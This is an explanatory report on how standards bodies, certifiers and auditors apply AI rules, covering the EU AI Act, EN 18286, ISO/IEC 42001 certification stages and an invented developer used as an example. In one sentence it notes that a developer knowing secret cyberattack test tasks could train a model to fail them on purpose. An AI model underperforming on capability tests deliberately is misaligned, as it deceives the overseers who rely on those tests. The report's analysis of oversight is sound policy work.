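# Private certifiers and standards bodies in AI governance, and how their assessments differ from auditing

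## The organisations between a regulator and an AI company

Private certifiers, standards bodies and auditors are organisations outside government that help to apply rules to companies. A standards body writes requirements for companies to follow. A certifier checks whether a company, process or product meets such requirements and, if it does, issues a certificate. An auditor examines evidence about what a company does and reports the findings, including any failures. Governments already use such organisations to oversee imported food and medical devices, and are now using them for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, depends on standards bodies to set out its requirements in detail and on private assessors to check some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

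Certifying and auditing look similar from the outside because in both, an independent assessor compares a company's documents with a list of requirements. A government that relies on either needs to know whether it would detect dangerous conduct at an AI developer. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) suggest in *Both eyes open* that detecting unsafe behaviour is more naturally an auditor's work, and that certifiers and standards bodies may have other main goals. Testing that suggestion requires knowing who these organisations are and which kind of "audit" is meant, because the field uses the word in at least two senses.

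### Regulation with three parties

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary to the usual two-party model of regulation, in which a regulator makes rules and a target must follow them. Its regulator-intermediary-target (RIT) model centres on the intermediary, an organisation through which the regulator partly reaches its target. Intermediaries may supply expertise, help companies carry out a rule, monitor what companies do, report back to the regulator on how the rule works in practice, or build trust among the people who depend on it. They may also write detailed requirements and issue certificates.

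Intermediaries often form chains. A companion article by the same three scholars, *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* (2017), gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA supplements its own inspectors with private auditors who monitor food imports, and it empowers other private bodies to accredit those auditors. The regulator at the top of a chain can also be a non-state body. The Marine Stewardship Council, a private programme for sustainable fishing, sets the rules and relies on independent auditors and accreditors to apply them.

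Intermediaries also tend to take on work beyond their mandate. *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* (Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019) discusses the auditors who certify fisheries for the Council. Their official job was to check compliance, but they became experts in the rules by applying them, and they used that expertise to advise the rule-maker and influence the rules.

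An organisation can be both a standards body and a certifier, so the terms are best read as names for roles. BSI, the British standards organisation, publishes standards, including the British edition of the vocabulary used below. It also acts as a certifier when it assesses devices as a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments required by EU law. According to Citeline's *Are Notified Bodies AI-Ready?*, BSI joined with the Japanese firm Citadel AI in that role to assess medical devices that contain AI.

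Intermediaries that do the same work can have different goals. An audit firm may care only about its fee, while a charity may monitor the same factory because it cares about the workers. In *Enriching the RIT framework*, the closing article of their 2017 volume, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress that these goals vary widely and that much depends on who selects the intermediary. They also warn of capture, in which one party comes to dominate another that is supposed to act independently.

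Scholars have begun to apply this framework to AI. Medzini (2025), in *Understanding Regulatory Intermediaries*, compares the EU's rules on medical devices, data-protection certification and high-risk AI, and identifies four groups of intermediaries in standard setting and conformity assessment. The three regimes rely on these groups to varying degrees. Sierra (2026), in *Governance by and of Intermediaries in the European Regime of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that notified bodies verify what AI companies do, while public authorities control the notified bodies through accreditation, designation and supervision. Sierra considers these controls thin and fragmented, even though the regime's credibility depends largely on the notified bodies' competence and independence. *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) classifies the intermediaries differently, as established auditors, new entrants and publicly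 accredited bodies.

### The vocabulary

From here on, a *norm* is any rule or expectation against which someone can check a company, such as a law, a standard, a code of practice or the company's own published policy. A *deviation* is a departure from a norm of safe development, whether or not it causes harm. A *standard* is a published document of requirements, usually agreed by a committee. The main committees for the AI Act are in three European organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) calls "standardisers" because they translate legislation into technical specifications. If the European Commission has requested such a standard and accepts it, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the part of the Act it covers.

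The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, maintain an international vocabulary for checking requirements, *Conformity assessment* (2020). It defines *conformity assessment* as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", a term that covers testing, inspection and certification. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out the EU's legal definition, which uses "whether" instead of "that". The definitions differ less than this wording suggests, since a note to the ISO/IEC definition allows for a negative outcome.

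A company that checks its own product performs a first-party conformity assessment, and a buyer who checks a supplier performs a second-party one. Only a third party is both independent of the provider and free of a user's interest in the product.

*Certification* is a narrower term. ISO/IEC define it as third-party attestation, which means that a third party issues a statement that someone has shown they meet the requirements. A company that fails the assessment therefore gets no certificate, and a certifier can suspend or withdraw one already issued, but the definition doesn't require the certifier to publish an account of what went wrong. According to the same ISO/IEC vocabulary, the assurance a certificate conveys is not in itself a legal guarantee.

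*Accreditation*, one level higher, is a third party's attestation that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. ISO itself issues no certificates and leaves that to outside certification bodies, although people often confuse these levels and call a company "ISO certified". ISO also notes that accreditation is not compulsory, and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. The EU's system is more centralised. Each member state has one national accreditation body. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's, explain that these bodies act as public authorities that assess and monitor private assessors.

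In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, an *audit* is a process of gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements fixed beforehand. ISO/IEC lists auditing under "selection and determination", the activities that come before review, decision and attestation. When a certifier says it has audited a company, it usually means that it has finished this step but has not yet decided whether to issue a certificate. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes a similar order, in which certification often follows an audit as formal recognition of the result.

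Writers on AI safety often use "auditing" in a different and more ambitious sense. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use it to mean a thorough check, by outsiders who can see much of what a leading developer keeps secret, of whether the developer's statements about safety and security are true and whether its models and conduct meet the standards that apply to them. Auditors would choose their own metrics where the company's were inadequate, and widen the audit if they found something unexpected. At the highest of four proposed levels of assurance, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

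From here on, *auditing* means independent examination of evidence about what a company does, by someone free to test the company's claims and report where they fail. The site visit and document review that a certifier carries out before granting a certificate is called a *management-system audit*, but this report treats it as part of certification. This distinction is a convention and leaves some overlap, because auditors in Brundage and colleagues' sense also compare companies with standards. Auditors and certifiers differ more in how free they are to look beyond a standard's requirements.

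### One developer and five organisations

Calder, an invented developer, has a model that writes software and can work for days without supervision. A committee at a standards body agrees that developers must test each model before public release for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that a named manager must sign off the results. Calder's customers want to see a certificate, so Calder adopts the standard.

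A certifier's staff visit Calder, read its testing procedure, pull the records of three past releases and interview the manager. Each release has a test report and a signature, so the certifier issues the certificate. The accreditation body assesses the certifier, not the safety of Calder's models. It checks whether the certifier's staff understand AI testing, whether Calder's fees could bias their judgement, and whether they would treat the next client in the same way.

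Some months later, an auditor with permission to read Calder's internal logs finds that its engineers used the newest model on the company's own servers for three weeks before anyone tested it. The certificate is still accurate because the standard covers only public release. However, Calder's published safety policy promised tests before any use. That promise is a norm, and the engineers deviated from it, although no harm followed. The auditor reports the finding to Calder's board and to the regulator, which orders the company to stop using untested models and later checks that it has.

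Brundage and colleagues want audits to reach this far, with auditors examining internal use as well as public products and holding companies to their own stated policies as well as to regulations and industry practice. But the example simplifies the difference between certification and auditing. A certifier would have examined much the same records if its standard had covered internal use, and an auditor with a narrower contract might never have opened them.

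In practice, some of the organisations between a regulator and an AI company may be absent. Jacobs and colleagues show that under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems in listed areas such as education, employment and law enforcement assess their own compliance through internal control, without a notified body. A provider of a biometric system may do the same if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body must normally take part. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* objects to this reliance on internal assessment and calls for independent third-party audits of high-risk systems.

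Auditing has a gap in oversight too. Certifiers can be accredited by bodies above them, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that someone set up an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, and that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. Calder's auditor may well be good at the job, but an outsider would have little evidence for judging that.

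### What the 2024 paper claims

Bova and colleagues' paper is mostly about how governments should pay auditors. It uses a game-theoretic model in which an auditor's quality is its chance of revealing an unsafe company. In one paragraph of section 5.1.1, they write that the model also applies to private certifiers and organisations that produce standards, since all of these "pursue some method of assessing" whether companies comply with a set of norms. They chose auditors because "it is more natural to think of them as detecting unsafe behaviour". Other intermediaries may be able to help make deviations more salient and so easier to detect, but "it is not necessarily their main goal".

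The passage contains three claims that can be tested separately:

- Auditors, certifiers and standards bodies assess companies by different methods.
- Certifiers and standards bodies can make deviations more salient, and so easier to detect.
- Detecting unsafe behaviour is not necessarily the main goal of certifiers and standards bodies.

The paragraph implies a difference in methods, but it refers only to "some method", which could mean several, and describes none. The phrase also fits standards bodies badly. An organisation that only writes standards, as ISO does, doesn't assess companies, so it can contribute to detection only through the people who use its documents. Testing the claim requires comparing procedures: who chooses the questions, what evidence the assessor may see, and what happens to an awkward finding.

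The claim about salience is cautiously worded ("may be able to contribute") and depends on two steps. A standard or certificate must make a deviation stand out, and the deviation must then be easier for someone to detect. Even if both steps hold, a deviation is not the same as unsafe behaviour. A missing signature at Calder would deviate from the standard but might endanger nobody, while a dangerous practice that no norm covers would not count as a deviation, however plainly it stood out.

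The remark about goals is harder to interpret because "it" is ambiguous. Strictly, "it" refers to making deviations salient. But the previous sentence is about detecting unsafe behaviour, and the contrast with auditors makes better sense if "it" means that, so the list above uses that reading. "Not necessarily" also makes the claim easy to defend, since one certifier with other priorities would be enough to support it, even if others focus on finding unsafe conduct. It would be more useful to test the stronger claim that certifiers and standards bodies generally have a goal other than detecting unsafe behaviour. Their results alone cannot settle this, since a certifier could uncover a good deal of unsafe conduct while aiming only to establish whether a client meets a standard.

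Bova and colleagues assert all this without arguing it at length, and they offer no evidence for the contrast with auditors. Their mathematics does not seem to depend on it. The preprint (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) has the same payoff formulas for AI companies as the published paper, but it called the same actors "private regulators", gave them powers that could include imposing fines and revoking licences, and had no counterpart to section 5.1.1. The published paper's terminology also fails to keep certifiers and auditors separate. Its review of auditing borrows a UK government scheme that classes conformity assessments as "governance audits", which check that companies follow procedures and principles. By that usage, the certifier who read Calder's testing procedure was also an auditor. According to the review, only empirical audits, which measure a system's effects on people, and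 technical audits, which probe where it can fail, give direct evidence about the systems themselves. On that view, the important distinction is between kinds of evidence, and a certifier or an auditor could provide either kind.

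## How standards bodies make a norm checkable

A standards body writes the requirement that an assessor applies, and sometimes the test method, but normally does not examine companies itself. Most people would accept the norm "test models for dangerous capabilities before release", but it does not specify which capabilities count, what qualifies as a test or when a release happens, so two competent assessors could examine the same company and disagree about whether it had complied. A standard can narrow that disagreement, but someone must first decide what the norm should mean.

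### How a committee writes a standard

Most standards come from committees whose members try to reach consensus. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out that each standards body has its own rules on who may take part, who sets the agenda and how members vote, and that these rules can strongly influence the result.

For the AI Act, the European Commission makes the proposal by sending CEN and CENELEC a *standardisation request*, which lists the legal requirements the standards must cover and sets a deadline. The two organisations gave this work to JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in 2021. A working group writes a draft, which then goes out for public *enquiry*. Any stakeholder in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*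 (2025). The working group resolves the comments, the national members normally hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the text. Further comments and experience can lead to a revised edition.

A committee can also start from an international text, because agreements with ISO and the IEC allow CEN and CENELEC to adopt international standards with or without changes. But in 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO/IEC, according to an earlier issue of the ETUC newsletter.

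The quality-management standard EN 18286 took almost a year to go from public draft to legal effect, not counting the time spent writing the draft. iTeh Standards' catalogue record for the draft, *prEN 18286*, shows that the enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. Its record for the finished text, *Artificial intelligence*, shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and a Commission decision gave it legal effect on 14 October.

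JTC 21 has over 1,000 experts, the most of any CEN-CENELEC technical committee, according to *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026). They join through national standards bodies and include academics, civil-society groups and industry representatives, many from the largest technology companies. JTC 21's counterpart at ISO/IEC, SC 42, has 51 participating and 26 observing members, including the national bodies of the United States, China and Russia. Some individuals sit on both committees.

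### Four kinds of requirement

Mueller and Yoo divide standards into technical ones, such as the USB-C connector specification, and management ones, which set out how an organisation should run itself. A finer division is more useful for assessment because different requirements call for different evidence.

A *management-system requirement* concerns how a company organises itself. It might oblige senior managers to assign responsibility for AI risks and review those risks every year. An assessor would look for policies, meeting minutes and staff who can explain their duties. A *process requirement* concerns a particular task, such as testing a model, and an assessor would look for records of that work.

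A *product requirement* concerns the AI system itself, for example that it must keep a log of its decisions or have a control that lets a person stop it. An assessor can check this by inspecting the system and its technical documentation. A *performance requirement* sets a measured result, such as a maximum error rate. Checking it takes test results and a test method that specifies the data, conditions and scoring closely enough for another laboratory to get a similar answer. One document can combine several of these. Mueller and Yoo cite a standard for operating systems in connected vehicles that contains both security requirements and methods for testing them.

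Record-keeping requirements can be useful even to an assessor who has no interest in the standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists incomplete documentation, poor logging and a lack of standardised tools and metrics among the obstacles to auditing AI, and reports that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. If a standard requires a company to keep test logs, an auditor may later use them to investigate something the standard's committee never considered.

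### One norm written three ways

The committee behind the standard that Calder, the invented developer, adopted could have written its norm in several ways. Here are three:

- **Vague clause:** The developer shall test models for dangerous capabilities before release.
- **Process clause:** Before release, the developer shall run the cyberattack tests in its written test plan on the final version of the model, record the results and have a named manager sign the record.
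- **Performance clause:** Before release, the final version of the model shall attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from the standard's collection of cyberattack tasks, and shall complete no more than five.

The table shows which deviations an assessor could establish under each clause, assuming access to the evidence that the clause calls for.

| What Calder does | Vague clause | Process clause | Performance clause |
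|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a model without any test | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Tests an early version and releases a later one | Unclear | Exposed | Exposed |
| Uses only very easy tests | Unclear | Missed | Exposed |
| Finds a strong ability to carry out cyberattacks and releases the model anyway | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
| Leaves the test record unsigned | Missed | Exposed | Missed |
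| Never tests whether the model can help to make biological weapons | Unclear | Missed | Missed |
| Uses the model internally for three weeks before testing it | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A certifier can easily check compliance with the process clause, because a test plan, a log and a signature are enough. But Calder writes the plan, so it can comply by testing for very little. It can also run a demanding test, record an alarming result, have the manager sign it and still comply, because the clause does not say what result would prevent a release.

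The performance clause comes closer to measuring danger, but running or repeating the test requires access to the model. The result also depends partly on chance. Suppose a model would complete 8% of all the tasks in the collection, when the intended limit is 5%. If its results on the 100 sampled tasks are independent, it will complete five or fewer, and so pass, about 18% of the time. With 200 tasks and a limit of ten, the chance of wrongly passing falls to about 7%. A committee that writes a performance clause therefore has to choose the size of the test as well as the limit. It also has to keep the tasks secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to fail them on purpose.

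The vague clause has one advantage, which is that an assessor could argue that "dangerous capabilities" include help with biological weapons, whereas the more precise clauses mention only cyberattacks. But Calder could dispute that reading, and the standard would not settle the matter. None of the three clauses covers the internal use. To fix that, the committee would have to extend the clause to cover any use, because a better test would not help.

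### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management-system standard that ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge, as Anda Bologa explains in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business AWS all hold certificates to it. A separate standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers that issue these certificates.

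To meet ISO/IEC 42001, Calder would have to make someone responsible for the risk that its model carries out cyberattacks, assess that risk and record what it decided to do. It would also have to watch for problems and deal with them. But the standard doesn't limit how many cyberattack tasks a model may complete, so Calder could follow the procedure carefully and still accept a risk that outsiders would reject. Bologa makes a similar point about Anthropic, whose certificate confirms that it has a process for managing risks but doesn't guarantee that nobody can misuse its Claude models. Some certificates also cover only part of a company's AI operations.

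ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality-management system either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that the ISO standard's goals and definitions differ from the Act's, so the Commission asked for a new European standard.

### Presumption of conformity

After CEN and CENELEC publish a *harmonised standard*, meaning one that the Commission requested, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the legal requirements. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and only then do companies that follow it gain a *presumption of conformity* with the law. According to the Commission, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

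Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the Act classes as high-risk. If the company followed a cited standard on accuracy, an authority that doubted the software would have to show that the software did not meet the Act's requirements despite meeting the standard. The company could instead meet the requirements in another way, but it would then have to show that its own method met them.

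The European Commission's 2025 request limits the presumption to the legal requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", and each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the requirements of the Act. A standard on quality management therefore gives a company no presumption that its software is accurate. If a standard covers a requirement badly, the presumption may protect a company that has done too little, so the Commission's review before it cites a standard is important.

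### One standard cited, the rest late

By late October 2026, the Commission had cited only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality-management system. The standard covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and is not specific to any sector, according to the scope statement in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Like ISO/IEC 42001, it mostly concerns how a company organises its work.

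The Commission's request covers ten areas, including risk management, datasets, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. JTC 21 has published documents that are not harmonised standards for the Act, so its output can look more complete than it is. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards and 35 in development, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. It lists the risk-management standard, prEN 18228, as in development. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity draft entered its enquiry on 7 May 2026 and describes objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its aim. Those criteria could help an assessor judge whether a company's security measure works, in addition to checking that it exists.

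The Commission made its first request in May 2023, over a year before the EU published the final Act, so the committee started work without a settled legal text. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the committee missed its first deadline of April 2025. The Commission then issued a revised request. Slides that JTC 21 presented to the Council of the EU give the new deadline as August 2026, but only EN 18286 was ready by then.

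In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well, though EN 18286 appears to have gone through a vote anyway. The organisations stressed that the working groups and the public could still comment, but when a draft skips the vote, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next edition. A company could then gain the presumption of conformity by following a text with flaws that commenters had already identified.

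The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems, partly because of late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for systems in listed areas, such as employment and education, were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

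### Standards for frontier models

These European standards concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, which include the most capable "frontier" models. Instead, it points developers to a code of practice, which it describes as a similar practical tool. Developers may rely on the code to show that they comply, but under the Digital Omnibus the code gives them no presumption of conformity.

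In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework. Its use is voluntary, and Bologa notes that it has no official certificate comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the department formed from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 to work with developers on voluntary testing and guidance. Hennessy and Mügge describe a US policy that rejects burdensome regulation but aims to lead in international standards.

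ISO/IEC 42001, the European harmonised standard and NIST's framework set no limit on what a frontier model may be able to do, and none has an equivalent of the performance clause written for Calder. An assessor judging whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release must therefore take the limit from elsewhere, such as the developer's own safety policy.

### Who should decide what a standard requires

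Mueller and Yoo defend private standards as the "second-best" way to govern AI. In their view, an ideal system would be expert, quick to adapt, cheap to enforce and democratically accountable, but no real institution can be all four, so they compare private standards with the main practical alternative, government regulation. Standards draw on the knowledge of people close to the technology, and committees can revise them faster than legislatures can change laws. Companies can also try competing standards and use the same one in many countries. Mueller and Yoo concede that standards are not binding, that industry may capture the committees and that the process may lack democratic legitimacy, but they believe better procedures and government support can make these problems manageable.

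The record on speed is mixed. ISO/IEC 42001 appeared seven months before the EU published the AI Act, while JTC 21 took more than three years from the Commission's first request to produce EN 18286. This comparison does not refute Mueller and Yoo, because they favour standards that companies adopt voluntarily, whereas JTC 21 has to match its standards to a detailed law. But ISO/IEC 42001 was also easier to write, because it lets each company decide how much risk to accept. Agreeing on a limit for every company would probably have taken longer.

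Critics object that such limits are questions of value. Hennessy and Mügge argue, for example, that how much bias is acceptable in an AI system is an ethical question beyond a standards body's technical expertise. Suppose software for ranking job applicants wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. It complies if a standard allows a gap of five percentage points, and fails if the limit is three. Measurement can establish the size of the gap, but not which limit is fair. The same is true of the limit of five cyberattack tasks in Calder's performance clause. A vague clause leaves this choice to the company or the assessor, so a committee that makes a norm easier to check often has to make more of these decisions itself.

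The composition of the committee therefore matters. Hennessy and Mügge report allegations from civil-society groups that large technology companies have co-opted JTC 21 and that its process lacks transparency. Outsiders have limited means of finding out whether industry experts control the outcome, which their number alone would not show. According to another issue of the ETUC newsletter, all ongoing standardisation projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. The dispute has also reached the European Ombudsman, the EU's official watchdog on maladministration. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An earlier Ombudsman document describes a complainant who had met the Commission in January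 2025 to ask about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21.

One reply to the critics is that the EU keeps control over what the committees produce. The Commission decides what to request, helps fund the work and can refuse to cite a standard that does not reflect the law. Its officials attend JTC 21's meetings, although the Commission maintains they do not take part in drafting. Hennessy and Mügge describe a more active role. They write that, by the EU's own admission, its representatives have intervened in working-group discussions to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights. Their account draws on more than fifty documents and on ten off-the-record interviews, which other researchers cannot check.

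These powers weaken the claim that private committees have the final say, but using them has drawbacks. Hennessy and Mügge warn that heavy intervention could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. Refusing to cite a standard also leaves companies without the presumption of conformity until someone produces a better text. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties partly because standards were late, so the Commission may find it hard to reject a weak standard as the new dates approach.

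## How a certifier assesses an AI company or system

The evidence a certifier gathers depends on what it is certifying. To certify how a company manages AI, the certifier's staff mostly read documents and interview people, whereas certifying a product normally requires someone to test it. OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers hold certificates for their management systems, and outsiders can easily mistake these certificates for proof that the developers' models have been certified as safe.

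### People, organisations and products

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) classifies certificates by their *object*, the product, process, person or organisation that a certificate describes. It also separates the *assessor*, who examines the object, from the certifier, who issues the certificate, because they may be different organisations.

They reviewed seven AI certification programmes and proposals, and rated four categories of them on three points. Feasibility is how practical a programme is to run. Accuracy, which they call "symbol-substance coupling", is whether certified objects meet the programme's criteria. Fit with purpose, or "means-ends coupling", is whether meeting those criteria achieves the programme's goal.

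| Object and certifier | Example | Feasibility | Accuracy | Fit with purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, certified by its own developer | European Commission's 2020 plan for low-risk AI | High | Low | Medium |
| AI system, certified by a third party | Malta's government programme | Medium | High | Medium |
| Person, certified by a third party | Finland's online course *Elements of AI* | Medium | Low | Low |
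| Organisation, certified by a third party | Danish label for IT security and data ethics | Medium | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements and are not entirely consistent. For third-party certification of systems, they rate accuracy as high in their table but medium in their text.

Certificates for people ranked lowest. Methods for making AI fair, safe or explainable change quickly, so a person's knowledge may soon be out of date. A knowledgeable engineer can also still build a bad system. The Finnish course gives a certificate to anyone who completes 90% of the exercises and scores at least 50% on them. That standard is reasonable for civic education, but an employer learns little from the certificate.

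A certificate can be accurate and still fail in its purpose. Cihon and colleagues give the example of a programme that requires developers to use a particular dataset because it represents different groups of people well. If a better dataset appears, a developer that follows the rule will keep its certificate but build a worse system than it could have built with the new one.

One recommendation for making certificates more accurate is for assessors to check continuously and gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. The international rules for certifying management systems only partly match this recommendation.

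### Applying for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Two documents govern certifiers that assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to management-system certifiers in every field. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form for assessing certifiers from India's accreditation body, NABCB, lists the requirements of both.

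Suppose Calder, a fictional developer, wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It applies to a certifier and describes its sites, staff, processes and outsourced work. It must also name any consultant who helped set up its management system. The certifier can decline the application, but must explain why.

Calder also proposes the *scope*, the activities that the certificate will cover. The certifier must ensure that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Calder records the scope in a *statement of applicability*, which also lists the controls Calder has chosen. The certifier then sets the scope of its own review after discussing it with Calder.

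Certificates vary widely in scope. LRQA (2025), a British certifier, gave the IT company ANS Group a certificate covering its use of Copilot, an AI tool made by another company, and its support, consulting and training for customers. ServiceNow, a business software company, has a certificate covering the AI agents and tools in its own platform, including those that use models it developed. Both companies can truthfully advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so a customer has to read the scope to learn what the certifier assessed.

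The certifier next works out how many days the review will take, based mainly on the company's role and how many of its people work on AI. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, gives estimates that the firm takes from ISO/IEC 42006. If Calder has 120 such people and counts as an AI producer, which designs and develops AI products, the estimate is 12 days of one reviewer's time. It rises to 16 days if Calder has several roles, and falls to eight for a company of the same size that only uses AI. A producer with ten people would need five days, so the estimate rises much more slowly than headcount. The time must also cover writing the report.

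ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for the reviewers, whom ISO calls auditors. Each must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI systems for at least one. As a group, they must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. A team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 reviews. Until the end of 2027, however, three reviews of information-security systems are enough, so someone with little experience of assessing AI companies may lead a review of one.

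The certifier must not advise Calder on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also must not carry out Calder's internal audits, even under another name. Reviewers may point out what Calder could improve, but they must not recommend a specific solution. These rules prevent the certifier from judging its own advice.

### The two stages of review

Calder agrees the dates and is told who the reviewers will be in time to object to any of them. During the visit, a guide accompanies each reviewer unless the team leader and Calder agree otherwise. The guide arranges interviews and may witness the review on Calder's behalf, but must not interfere.

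Before the review, the certifier asks whether Calder will withhold any relevant information as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. Under the rules, the certifier has no automatic right to see everything, but if it decides it can't review the management system adequately without the withheld information, the review has to wait until Calder grants access.

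Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents. The reviewers read Calder's AI policy, risk assessment and procedures, and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by an accreditation body, adds that they also check whether Calder is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews. Afterwards they tell Calder about anything that could count as a failure in stage 2. When it schedules stage 2, the certifier must consider how long Calder needs to fix these problems.

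In stage 2 the reviewers visit Calder to check whether it does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch people work and read records. The rules allow other methods but do not require the reviewers to test a model or repeat any of Calder's tests.

Certifiers sometimes have to check a company against its own policies as well as the requirements a standards committee wrote. ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". Calder, for example, broke its published safety policy by using an untested model internally. If that policy is part of the management system under review, an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier has to consider whether Calder follows it. A certifier with a narrower standard, such as one that covers only public release, does not.

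The reviewers may not find the deviation, because they look only at a sample. Suppose Calder started using 40 new model versions internally last year, and used two of them before testing. If a reviewer picks five versions at random and checks their records, the chance of missing both untested ones is about 76%. With ten versions it is still about 56%. A reviewer could do better by choosing the riskiest versions, and the rules ask only for "appropriate sampling". But a reviewer who starts from the file of completed tests may never find a model that nobody tested, since it has no entry in that file. To find the gap, the reviewer would have to compare a list of the models in use with the test records.

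The rules require the reviewers to disclose this uncertainty. They must tell Calder at the closing meeting that their evidence came from a sample, and they must include a disclaimer saying so in the written report.

If reviewers find an immediate and significant danger, the team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier. The certifier then decides what to do, such as changing the plan or ending the review. NABCB's list contains no general duty to alert a regulator. The certifier may not disclose information about Calder to a third party without Calder's consent, with exceptions such as disclosures required by law.

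### Nonconformities and the decision

If the reviewers find that Calder hasn't met a requirement, they record a *nonconformity*. They have to link it to a specific requirement and describe the evidence in detail. A dangerous practice that breaks no requirement therefore can't be a nonconformity, although a reviewer might mention it as an opportunity for improvement.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 grades a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor if it doesn't. One unsigned test record at Calder would probably be minor, but many unsigned records, or the lack of a working process for testing models, could be major. The grade reflects the weakness in the management system, so an isolated lapse with serious consequences might still be minor.

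Calder must analyse the cause of each nonconformity and propose a correction, and the reviewers may not suggest either. For a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify that Calder has fixed the problem before it grants a certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept Calder's plan, so a company can receive its certificate while minor problems remain open.

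The reviewers recommend whether to certify Calder, but someone else at the certifier makes the decision. This person checks that the report contains enough information and that Calder has dealt with the nonconformities as required. The decision-maker can catch a weak argument or an unsupported recommendation, but depends on the evidence the reviewers collected. ISO/IEC 42006 allows the decision-maker to have only general knowledge of the field, provided another person who is technically qualified reviews the report.

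### Surveillance, renewal and secrecy

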